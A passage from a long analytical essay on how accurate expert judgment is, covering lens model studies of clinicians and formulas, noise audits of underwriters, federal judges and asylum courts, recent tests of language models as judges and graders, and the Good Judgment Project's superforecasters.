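| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
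| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. The judges' weights apparently added little beyond whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. People had still chosen the cues and determined their directions, and Dawes thought their expertise lay in doing this.

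Some rows are less reliable than others. The judges of graduate grades were themselves students, and the admissions committee's 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from only 23 applicants. In the psychosis task, which had trained clinicians as judges and many cases, random weights predicted only slightly better than the judges and much worse than fitted weights.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with working professionals. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. After interviews, tests and group exercises, they rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership and judgment, and then on overall fit with the job. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall rating and mechanical combinations of the seven dimension ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

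The researchers drew random weights in two ways and ran each version 10,000 times. One version applied a single set of weights to all candidates. The other drew a new set for each candidate, so the rule was neither accurate nor consistent.

| Method of combining the ratings | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
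| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights in the sample | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A single set of random weights, applied to every candidate, beat the experts in 77 percent of draws at Company A and in every draw for both samples at Company B. Each sample's candidates stayed the same across draws, so the results might differ with new candidates. At Company B, the experts' overall ratings were hardly more accurate than scores computed with a different set of random weights for each candidate. The experts may have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings contained, which would make their result look worse.

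Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistency matters more than the weights themselves. But each of their samples pools the ratings of 23 to 30 assessors, so the data don't distinguish inconsistency within one assessor from differences between assessors. Two perfectly consistent psychologists with different standards would look like one inconsistent judge. Some of the lost accuracy must come from differences between assessors, and the samples were too small to measure each assessor separately.

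### Why crude weights do nearly as well as the best ones

Any linear formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is simply G × Re. Crude weights do well because G stays high even when the weights are some way off. Suppose two uncorrelated cues matter in the ratio 1 to 2, and a formula weights them equally. The correlation between its predictions and those of the best formula is

G = (1×1 + 1×2) / √[(1² + 1²)(1² + 2²)] = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95

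If the best formula has an accuracy of 0.70, a formula with equal weights has an accuracy of 0.66. Even a formula that reverses the weights, giving twice the weight to the less important cue, has a G of 0.80. The weights matter even less when the cues overlap. If the two cues correlate 0.5, G rises to 0.98 for equal weights and 0.93 for reversed ones, because a candidate who scores high on one cue usually scores high on the other. Near the best weights, changing the weights hardly changes accuracy, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum".

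Equal weights must also beat random ones on average, for the same reason that an average of several judges tends to beat a typical judge. Averaging thousands of random formulas cancels out their uneven weights and leaves equal ones.

More surprisingly, equal weights can beat weights fitted to real outcomes. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The study of graduate grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or 9 cases per cue. Equal weights may be wrong, but they don't change from sample to sample. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* cites a proof by Davis-Stober and colleagues that equal weights have less variance than ordinary regression estimates.

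The flat maximum holds only if the signs are right, and strong negative correlations between the cues can make the weights matter a great deal. Equal weights also do badly when a few good cues sit among many useless ones. If only one of ten uncorrelated cues predicts anything, equal weighting gives a G of 0.32 and loses two thirds of the attainable correlation. The loss was smaller in the psychosis task, where equal weights on all 11 scales reached 0.34 and the best weights reached 0.46.

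### How much of the shortfall belongs to the judge

Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the components over 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Mean accuracy was 0.55, with Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80, G at 0.81 and C at 0.05. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, mean accuracy was 0.49, with Re at 0.74, Rs at 0.83, G at 0.68 and C at 0.17. The 2008 version of *Determinants of linear judgment* in *Psychological Bulletin* covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

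Many of these studies let people practise and learn from feedback, which professionals often can't do. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) left such studies out of *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* and found lower accuracy. The table splits the gap between each group's accuracy and a perfect correlation of 1 at Re. The judge's part is below Re, and the task's part is above it.

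| Studies | Judge | Copy of the judge | Best linear formula | Judge's part | Task's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, field studies | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, all tasks | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
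| Kaufmann and colleagues, experts | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

When accuracy is measured by correlation, about half of experts' shortfall from perfect accuracy comes from their judgment and half from the task. When it is measured by the share of variation in outcomes explained, judgment accounts for about two fifths of the shortfall. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts explained 24 percent of the variation and the best linear formulas explained 55 percent, so 31 points of the shortfall come from the experts' judgment and 45 from the task.

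Most of the accuracy that experts lose comes from how they weight the evidence. A formula that copies their weights gains only about 0.02 over them, whereas the best weights would add another 0.23. Inconsistency lowers the experts' accuracy by about 0.09, but their knowledge outside the linear model offsets about 0.06 of that. Kaufmann and Wittmann found a similar result in a later analysis of 52 tasks, where such formulas gained 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices. Correcting a subset of the tasks for measurement error gave a much larger overall gain of 0.23, but some of the corrections rest on assumed reliabilities. The gain from copying demonstrates that experts are inconsistent, but the formula usually recovers only a small part of the accuracy they lose.

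Some experts have almost no lost accuracy for a formula to recover. In one weather study, two experts and two students forecast the next day's temperatures, and their forecasts correlated 0.96 with the actual temperatures. Formulas built from the forecasters' own judgments were exactly as accurate as the forecasters.

The estimate of the judge's part is probably too high, because most of these studies computed Re on the same cases used to fit the weights. In two of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues include, clinicians predicted violence by 40 psychiatric inpatients from 19 cues. With so few patients per cue, a regression would produce an Re of about 0.7 even if the cues were unrelated to violence. Noise in the fitted weights also lowers G, so the judges' weights look worse than they were. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that only new cases can properly test a copied formula.

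The average Re has a different weakness, because about four fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter often decides how predictable the outcome will be. Such an average is a poor guide to how predictable parole outcomes or illnesses are. Laboratory tasks also tend to have few cues, which makes the cues easier to weight. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, and every field study had more than three. The field and expert rows are therefore the better guide to professional work, although they rest on far fewer tasks.

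Practice can reduce the judge's part of the shortfall. In the learning experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that telling people the outcomes of their judgments contributed to this gain. Telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help them match and apply the weights. A parole board or admissions committee that only learns how its cases turned out may therefore improve slowly, if at all.

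### A ceiling for linear rules only

Re is the highest accuracy a weighted sum of the measured cues can reach, and other predictors may do better. Suppose a patient relapses whenever exactly one of two signs is present, and all four combinations of the signs are equally common. Neither sign alone correlates with relapse, so Re is 0, but a doctor who knows the rule is still right every time. Her judgments have no linear relation to the signs either, so in the lens model her Rs is 0 and her C is 1, and a weighted sum fitted to her judgments would be useless. "Consistency" is a loose name for Rs, because a judge with a low Rs may be erratic or may be responding to combinations of cues.

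When an expert's judgments differ from those of a linear formula built from them, the reason usually seems to be that the expert is inconsistent. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which linear formulas predicted clinicians' judgments about as well as the clinicians' own repeated judgments did, which suggests that the formulas missed few patterns in how the clinicians judged. Linear formulas can also approximate many nonlinear rules. The true value of the ellipses in Dawes's table came from multiplying their size, shape and greyness together in pairs, yet predictions from an equal-weight formula correlated 0.97 with it. The approximation works when each cue pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the other cues are, which isn't the case in the relapse example, where the second sign reverses the meaning of the first.

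A judge may also have cues that the researcher never measured. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as evidence that judges were using information missing from the models. Re, like any formula's accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on the best attainable accuracy, provided it holds up on new cases. A nonlinear rule or a better-informed predictor might remove some of the error attributed to the task.

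## How much professionals disagree when they judge the same case

Researchers can compare experts with formulas only where they have a record of the outcome, and much professional work never produces one. An underwriter who quotes too high a premium loses the customer and doesn't find out what the policy would have cost. Even without outcomes, researchers can measure one part of the error, the scatter among judgments that should be the same, which is called noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Noise* that it is often large and that organisations rarely notice it.

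They compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target can't see the bull's-eye, and so can't tell whether a tight cluster of holes is in the right place. A wide scatter, though, is as visible from behind as from the front. If each judgment is the right value plus an error, then for any two judgments of one case

first judgment − second judgment = first error − second error

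The right value cancels out, so the two can differ only if at least one of them is wrong.

A noise audit measures how much professionals in an organisation disagree when they judge the same case. The auditors write realistic cases, have several professionals judge each one independently, and measure the spread of answers to each case, which they can do without knowing the correct answer.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* attributes the neglect of noise partly to researchers' much greater attention to bias. Kahneman and his co-authors think this imbalance is unjustified, because noise and bias count equally in squared error. If judgments follow a bell curve, bias is as large as noise only when 84 percent of judgments err in the same direction.

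### Insurance premiums and claims

The book began with an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote five cases for underwriters, who set premiums for risks such as fraud at a bank, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases without knowing the purpose of the exercise. For every pair of employees who judged the same case, the auditors divided the difference between the two figures by their average.

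Most of the executives had expected a difference of 10 percent or less. Kahneman and colleagues later asked 828 senior executives from other industries, whose median answer was 10 percent. The actual median difference was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for adjusters. In a typical pair of underwriters, one might have quoted $9,500 and the other $16,700. One senior executive guessed that these differences cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost customers and underpriced contracts.

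When an asset management company asked 42 of its experienced investors to value a stock from the same one-page description, the median difference between their valuations was 41 percent. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes audits of two financial firms where judgments differed by an average of 48 and 60 percent. Executives had expected 5 to 10 percent.

### Federal judges and sixteen defendants

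The fullest audit of judges published its tables, so anyone can recalculate the results. It grew out of a complaint by Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who wrote in 1973 that American sentences depended too much on who imposed them. He cited two men with no criminal record who had cashed counterfeit cheques. One got 15 years for a cheque of $58.40, and the other got 30 days for a cheque of $35.20. In 1974, 50 judges sentenced the same hypothetical defendants, and in 16 of 20 cases they did not all agree on whether to imprison the offender.

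*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a survey of a national sample of federal judges. In autumn 1979, interviewers visited the judges in their chambers and showed them 16 short descriptions of offenders convicted of bank robbery or fraud. Each description included seven facts, among them the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The judges stated how long each offender should actually spend in prison. The analysis covers 208 judges and 3,328 sentences, which averaged seven years.

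Kahneman and colleagues divide the noise in such data into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is the variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is the variation that remains in how judges respond to particular cases, for example when a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders. Every sentence is then a sum of four parts:

sentence = overall average + case effect + judge's level error + pattern error

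One cell of the book's illustration shows the calculation. The average sentence for the case is 3.7 years. The judge averages 5.0 years over all the cases, 2.0 below the overall average, so his level error is −2.0. If judges differed only in severity, he would give 1.7 years in this case. He gives 4, so his pattern error is +2.3.

The amount of each kind of noise is the average of its squared errors over all 3,328 sentences. The two amounts add up to the total because each judge's pattern errors sum to zero, which makes the cross terms zero. Clancy and colleagues published the sums of squares, and the rest of the table is calculated from them.

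| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Average square | Square root, in years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 49,735 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 45% |
| Level noise | 23,916 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 21% |
| Pattern noise | 37,985 | 11.4 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Level and pattern noise together | 61,901 | 18.6 | 4.3 | 55% |

More than half the variation in prison terms came from differences between judges. The average sentence was seven years. If sentences for a case follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 4.9 years on the same case.

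Kahneman and colleagues give smaller figures of 3.4 years for total noise, about 2.4 for each component, and 3.8 for the average difference. They moved 11 percentage points of the variation from noise to differences between cases, reasoning that it came from combinations of case features. This looks like a mistake. They put the variance of the 16 average sentences at 15 and treat it as 56 percent of the total, but in the published table 15 is 45 percent of the total. That 45 percent already includes every difference between the cases, so the larger noise figures seem to be correct.

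Disagreement among judges about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery accounts for 11.7 of the 34 percentage points of pattern noise, and disagreement about how much a criminal record should matter accounts for another 4.8. The judges also disagreed about what prison was for. In most of the cases, no single goal, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, had majority support.

### The same judge on another day

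A third kind, occasion noise, is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives an example of each kind from radiation oncology. A doctor who always outlines larger areas for treatment than her colleagues do adds level noise, one who treats a certain type of tumour unusually adds pattern noise, and one whose outlines change with fatigue adds occasion noise.

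In the sentencing data, each judge sentenced each offender only once, so the pattern noise includes an unknown amount of occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues used invented numbers to illustrate a repeated test, in which three judges each sentence the same case three times.

| Sentence in years | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second time | 4 | 5 | 6 |
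| Third time | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge's average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The variances of the judges' sentences around their own averages are 0.67, 0 and 2.67. The mean of these variances is 1.11, and its square root, 1.05 years, is the occasion noise. The judges' three averages have a variance of 0.67, which measures the stable disagreement between judges. Adding this to the 1.11 gives 1.78, the variance of all nine sentences. One case isn't enough to separate the stable disagreement into level noise and pattern noise.

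Good measurements of how much professionals disagree with their own earlier judgments are scarce, because they tend to recognise a case and repeat their previous answer. Kahneman and colleagues cite two studies that avoided this problem. In one, software developers estimated how long the same tasks would take on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. In the other, experts at a major American wine competition unknowingly tasted the same wines twice and gave only 18 percent of them the same score both times.

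### Asylum decisions

Courts that assign cases at random provide a natural version of the audit. Judges in the same courthouse get a similar mix of cases, so large differences in their average decisions must come from the judges themselves. TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, compares immigration judges only within the same court because applicants' nationalities and access to lawyers vary a lot from city to city.

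Judges differ greatly in how often they grant asylum. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, the choice of judge could change a typical applicant's chance of asylum by more than 56 percentage points. In 2008, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adjusted statistically for differences between cases. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to get asylum from the most generous judge as from the least generous.

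Comparing the two most extreme judges exaggerates how much a typical pair differs. But grant rates also miss some disagreement, because they measure only level noise, the differences in judges' average leniency. Two judges who each grant half their cases have the same grant rate, even if they would disagree about every applicant.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n people judge a case whose right value is T. They share a bias b, and each has an independent personal error e with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The average of their judgments is

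T + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the n errors has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The bias is the same in every judgment and passes through the average unchanged:

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

If four judges sentenced independently and averaged their answers, the noise in the 1981 study would fall from 4.3 years to about 2.2. Averaging would not remove a bias the judges shared, so if judges across the country were too harsh on bank robbers, the panel would be just as harsh.

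Asking one person twice helps much less than asking two people, because only occasion noise differs between the two answers. Vul and Pashler tested this with general-knowledge questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. According to Kahneman and colleagues, averaging a person's two guesses gave about a tenth of the benefit of a second person's opinion, or a third if three weeks passed between guesses. In the model above, this fraction is the share of noise variance that comes from the occasion. A third is probably the better estimate, since people asked again immediately remember their first answer.

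The effect of averaging also makes it possible to work out how much clinicians disagreed in a study that never set out to measure noise. Noise in medicine usually goes by other names. None of the studies in a 2025 review of many specialties, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, discussed it directly. Goldberg's 29 clinical psychologists, who all rated the same patient profiles, took part in a noise audit in all but name. If the judges are equally accurate and each pair's ratings correlate ρ, averaging n of them multiplies their accuracy by

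√[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised the correlation with the diagnoses from 0.28, the figure for a typical psychologist, to 0.35. That implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between any two psychologists' ratings. At that level, two psychologists who each called half the patients psychotic would have disagreed about nearly 30 percent of them, despite having the same test results.

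By this formula, the average judgment of even an unlimited number of such psychologists would have reached only about 0.35, while Goldberg's five-scale rule reached 0.44. The remaining gap came from errors the psychologists shared, which averaging could not have removed.

### From scatter to headroom

When professionals disagree about the same case, the size of their disagreement sets a minimum on their average error. If two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same policy, their errors must add up to at least $7,200, whatever the right premium is, so their average error is at least $3,600. In the insurance audit, half the pairs had an average error of at least 27 percent of their mean quote. All of this error counts toward the gap between human and attainable accuracy, because the professionals had the same file and nothing in it could justify their different answers.

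Disagreement among professionals doesn't imply that anyone could predict the outcome well. Suppose half of a group of forecasters give a fair coin a 30 percent chance of landing heads and the other half give it 70 percent. Their expected Brier score is 0.29. If they all said 50 percent, it would fall to 0.25, but they would still know nothing about the next toss. Stock pickers or political analysts could similarly disagree enormously in a noise audit even if the best possible forecast in their field were barely better than a constant guess.

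Low noise is poor evidence of accuracy. A parole board that refuses every application has no noise, even if many of its refusals are mistaken. The rest of the error can be measured only when the outcomes are known, as they are in forecasting tournaments. Satopää and colleagues attribute a large part of superforecasters' advantage in these tournaments to lower noise.

The argument also assumes that the judges' cases have a right answer. Kahneman and colleagues accept that their error equation applies to predictions and not to decisions about values. In the sentencing study, they treat the average sentence as the just one, but acknowledge that it is probably biased in some cases. Two judges who agree on the risk that a robber will reoffend may still disagree about what he deserves, and greater intelligence would not necessarily resolve that disagreement. The claims adjusters were estimating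 a cost, so their 43 percent is better evidence that accuracy could improve than the judges' 4.9 years, although the judges' disagreement may be the greater injustice.

### Whether the audits exaggerate

A judge who reads only seven facts on a card may have to guess at details a real case file would supply, and differences between judges' guesses would look like noise. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figures are an indication of disagreement, not a precise measure of how much real sentences vary. They also cite research suggesting that people who make sentencing and parole decisions use only about five factors anyway.

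Kahneman and colleagues think the cards understate disagreement. Judges saw the cases one after another, which made it easier to be consistent, and a full file gives them more details to disagree about.

Actual prison sentences support the critics on level noise. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges with similar caseloads and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987. The level noise in the 1981 study implies a difference of about three years, or 43 percent. Geography could explain part of the gap between the studies, since the 1981 sample was national and southern judges were considerably harsher. Even so, the 1981 study's hypothetical cases probably exaggerated how much judges differ in severity. They may not have exaggerated total noise as much, because pattern noise was the larger component in 1981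 and average sentences don't measure it.

Kahneman and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful, and use the word noise only for variation that an organisation doesn't want. Few people want film critics to agree about everything, research teams are more likely to find a vaccine if they try different approaches, and traders who disagree about a share price make a market possible. Investors at competing firms can usefully disagree too, but when a firm picks one of its 42 investors more or less at random to value a stock, it gains nothing from the other 41 having different opinions.

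Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback are persuaded by the evidence that differences in judges' philosophies of sentencing were the main source of unwarranted disparity before federal sentencing guidelines took effect in the late 1980s. Some lawyers regard a judge's freedom to apply a philosophy as part of individual justice. Even if that justifies the judge's choice, a defendant can get several extra years because of which judge was randomly assigned. After the guidelines took effect, the difference between judges that Anderson and colleagues measured fell from 17 to 11 percent.

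In a blog post on Gaurav Sood's review of *Noise* by Kahneman et al, the statistician Andrew Gelman is convinced that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. That is a good reason to doubt some of the proposed remedies, but less reason to doubt the audits, which measure disagreement directly and don't depend on a theory of its causes.

### Language models given the same cases

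Since 2025, researchers have begun to test language models on cases that people judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which applied precedent correctly. This difference reflects a bias the judges shared more than disagreement among them.

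*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with one another much more than language models did on the same legal questions, even though the models came from different families and the researchers varied their settings and prompts. But models can agree because they share the same errors, as Goldberg's psychologists did.

AI models also disagree when they grade the same answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as graders of other models' answers. At a setting that allows its output to vary, a model gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86 percent of the time. Different models agreed with each other 76 percent of the time. Earlier studies found 81 and 66 percent agreement among people on two comparable tasks, though with different material.

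*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a similar pattern. Three models scored the same answers, and the spread between models was two to four times the spread within one model over ten runs. Some of this was level noise, meaning differences in the models' average scores. On a scale from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source text, one model averaged 0.898 and another 0.823. An agency that used a single model for every case would eliminate disagreement between judges, but that model's severity and quirks would bias every case, and repeating the audit with the same model would not reveal the bias.

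A single model can give different answers when a question is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, using two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. On all four types of task, answers varied more between the two wordings than between two runs of an identical prompt. Averaging over several wordings should reduce this variation, for the same reason that averaging over several judges does.

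## How much more accurate the best human forecasters are than ordinary experts

Political experts seldom make forecasts precise enough to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to make such forecasts. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, draws on about 82,000 of them, collected over nearly two decades. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a government's debt rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability to each.

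Tetlock measured calibration and discrimination separately, and compared the experts with a guesser who gives every outcome the same chance. The average expert did only slightly better. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), many experts did worse than chance, and none did as well as simple algorithms, such as a rule that projects the recent trend in each case. Formal statistical models also beat all the experts.

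An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than someone who gives every outcome the same probability. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three, so giving each a probability of one third scores 0.67. Suppose an expert names one outcome with complete certainty and is right half the time, whereas random picks would be right only a third of the time. She scores 2 for each miss and 0 for each hit, so she averages 1.0, which is worse than 0.67 because lower scores are better.

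The experts differed more in how they thought than in what they knew. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and doubt their own forecasting ability. Hedgehogs had the lowest scores and foxes the highest, but even the foxes scored lower than the algorithms.

This result may mean that politics is so unpredictable that nobody can do much better than Tetlock's experts, except by projecting trends. It is also possible that some people could do far better and nobody had looked for them.

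### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for several hundred world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs.

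*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers at any time. They earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, but a leader board showed who was doing best.

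The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions, so they could measure what each one contributed. Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to guard against overconfidence. Others took a course on imagining scenarios, which helped less, and the rest had no training. Separately, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. (Another group traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast.)

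At the end of the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the 12 conditions. These 60 superforecasters spent the second year in five elite teams. The table shows second-year Brier scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the doubled version of the score, so the table halves their figures.

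| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Midway through the time a question was open, training cut an individual's error score by 8 percent, working in a team cut it by 18 percent, and the two together cut it by 28 percent. Superforecasters scored 51 percent lower than untrained individuals and 32 percent lower than trained teams.

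The training effect is small, but the course took less than an hour and still helped months later. The effect may be an underestimate, because some people in the second year's untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before. But trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, and the second-year training effect was statistically significant only in the middle period.

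The superforecasters' margin is harder to interpret because they were not randomly assigned. They also answered 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Their lead over trained teams therefore reflects much more work, as well as selection and collaboration.

### Pooling and sharpening the forecasts

The project submitted a pooled forecast for each question, and the pooling method also improved accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the most successful method. It converts each person's probability to odds, takes a geometric mean, and raises the result to a power estimated from data. It gives more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasts from people who have a good record or put in more effort.

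A power greater than 1 pushes the pooled forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. This "sharpening" can be correct when several forecasters are cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84 percent. A simple average gives only 70 percent, but raising the average odds to the power of 2 gives 84. If both forecasters had read the same article, though, 70 percent would already be correct and the sharpened forecast would be too extreme, which is why the researchers estimated the power instead of fixing it in advance.

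The pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86 percent of cases. The pooling algorithm scored as much as 60 percent better than the simple mean of a control group's forecasts. That figure overstates the algorithm's contribution if the project's pool also included people who were better trained and better selected than the control group. The gains from selection and pooling overlap in any case. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that algorithms of this kind generally do not improve superforecasters' accuracy much.

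Kokotajlo quotes a rougher breakdown from Tetlock. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd's average by about 10 percent, prediction markets beat the teams by about 20 percent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. Compounded, these margins imply that superforecaster teams had Brier scores 39 to 50 percent lower than the crowd's.

### Skill, luck and effort

With thousands of volunteers and about a hundred questions a year, some people would have reached the top 2 percent by luck, and their later scores would have fallen back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues found no such decline in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters avoided it two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many subjects.

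Kokotajlo reports that, across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. If each year's score were the sum of a stable component and luck that was independent from year to year, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that about two thirds of the variation between forecasters was stable. But the stable part includes more than ability, because people who work hard one year tend to work hard the next, and many participants stayed in the same experimental condition.

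The two measures are inconsistent unless something else helped the superforecasters. On a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about 27 percent of the top 2 percent in that group a year later, and the original group's average would fall from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.6. The natural explanation for the missing decline is that the elite teams made their members better, which offset the loss of the luck that had helped some of them qualify. The researchers didn't randomly assign some top forecasters to ordinary teams, so nobody knows exactly how well the superforecasters would have done in the second year without this help.

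*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined which traits predict accuracy, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Better forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. According to Kokotajlo, a model that combined these traits with training, teamwork, and the time people spent deliberating and updating had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which leaves well over half the variation unexplained. The strongest single behavioural predictor was how often people updated their forecasts, so some of what looks like rare foresight is probably a habit of checking the news and revising forecasts.

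When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10 percent, accuracy fell significantly, so differences like that between 33 and 28 percent contained real information.

### Where the gains came from

The Good Judgment Project's researchers had designed the training to correct biases, and thought of superforecasters as people who noticed clues that others missed. Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague later tested both ideas with the BIN model, a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise.

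The model starts with everything that bears on an event, including developments that haven't happened yet. It adds all of this up into a single number, X, scaled so that its variance is 1, and the event happens if X is above zero. A forecaster knows only some of it and misreads some of that, and so works from an impression, R. Satopää and colleagues define the three components as follows:

bias = average of R − average of X

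information = covariance of R and X

noise = variance of R − covariance of R and X

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. Noise is whatever variation in the forecaster's impressions is left once the part connected with the outcome has been removed. The forecaster then turns the impression into a probability:

stated probability = Φ(R / √(1 − information))

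Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The formula is exactly right for somebody with no bias or noise. For that person, X is equally likely to be above or below R, and its remaining variance is 1 minus the information. The model assumes that real forecasters use the same formula because they are unaware of their bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and no researcher could detect either from their forecasts.

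Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. They estimated that untrained individuals had a bias of 0.36, information of 0.32 and noise of 1.02, where a positive bias means expecting too much change from the status quo. Superforecasters had a bias of −0.09, information of 0.60 and noise of 0.28. Noise therefore made up about three quarters of the variance in untrained individuals' impressions and about a third of the variance in superforecasters'.

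Suppose a forecaster's impression of an event should be −0.5. An untrained individual should then say 27 percent, but noise of one standard deviation in either direction would change that to 3 or 73 percent. A superforecaster should say 21 percent, and noise of the typical size would change that to 5 or 52 percent.

The effect of each of the three components on the Brier score depends on the other two, so its measured contribution depends on the order in which they change. Satopää and colleagues averaged each component's contribution over all six possible orders. The last three columns show how much each component reduces the expected Brier score, as a percentage of the first group's score.

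| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
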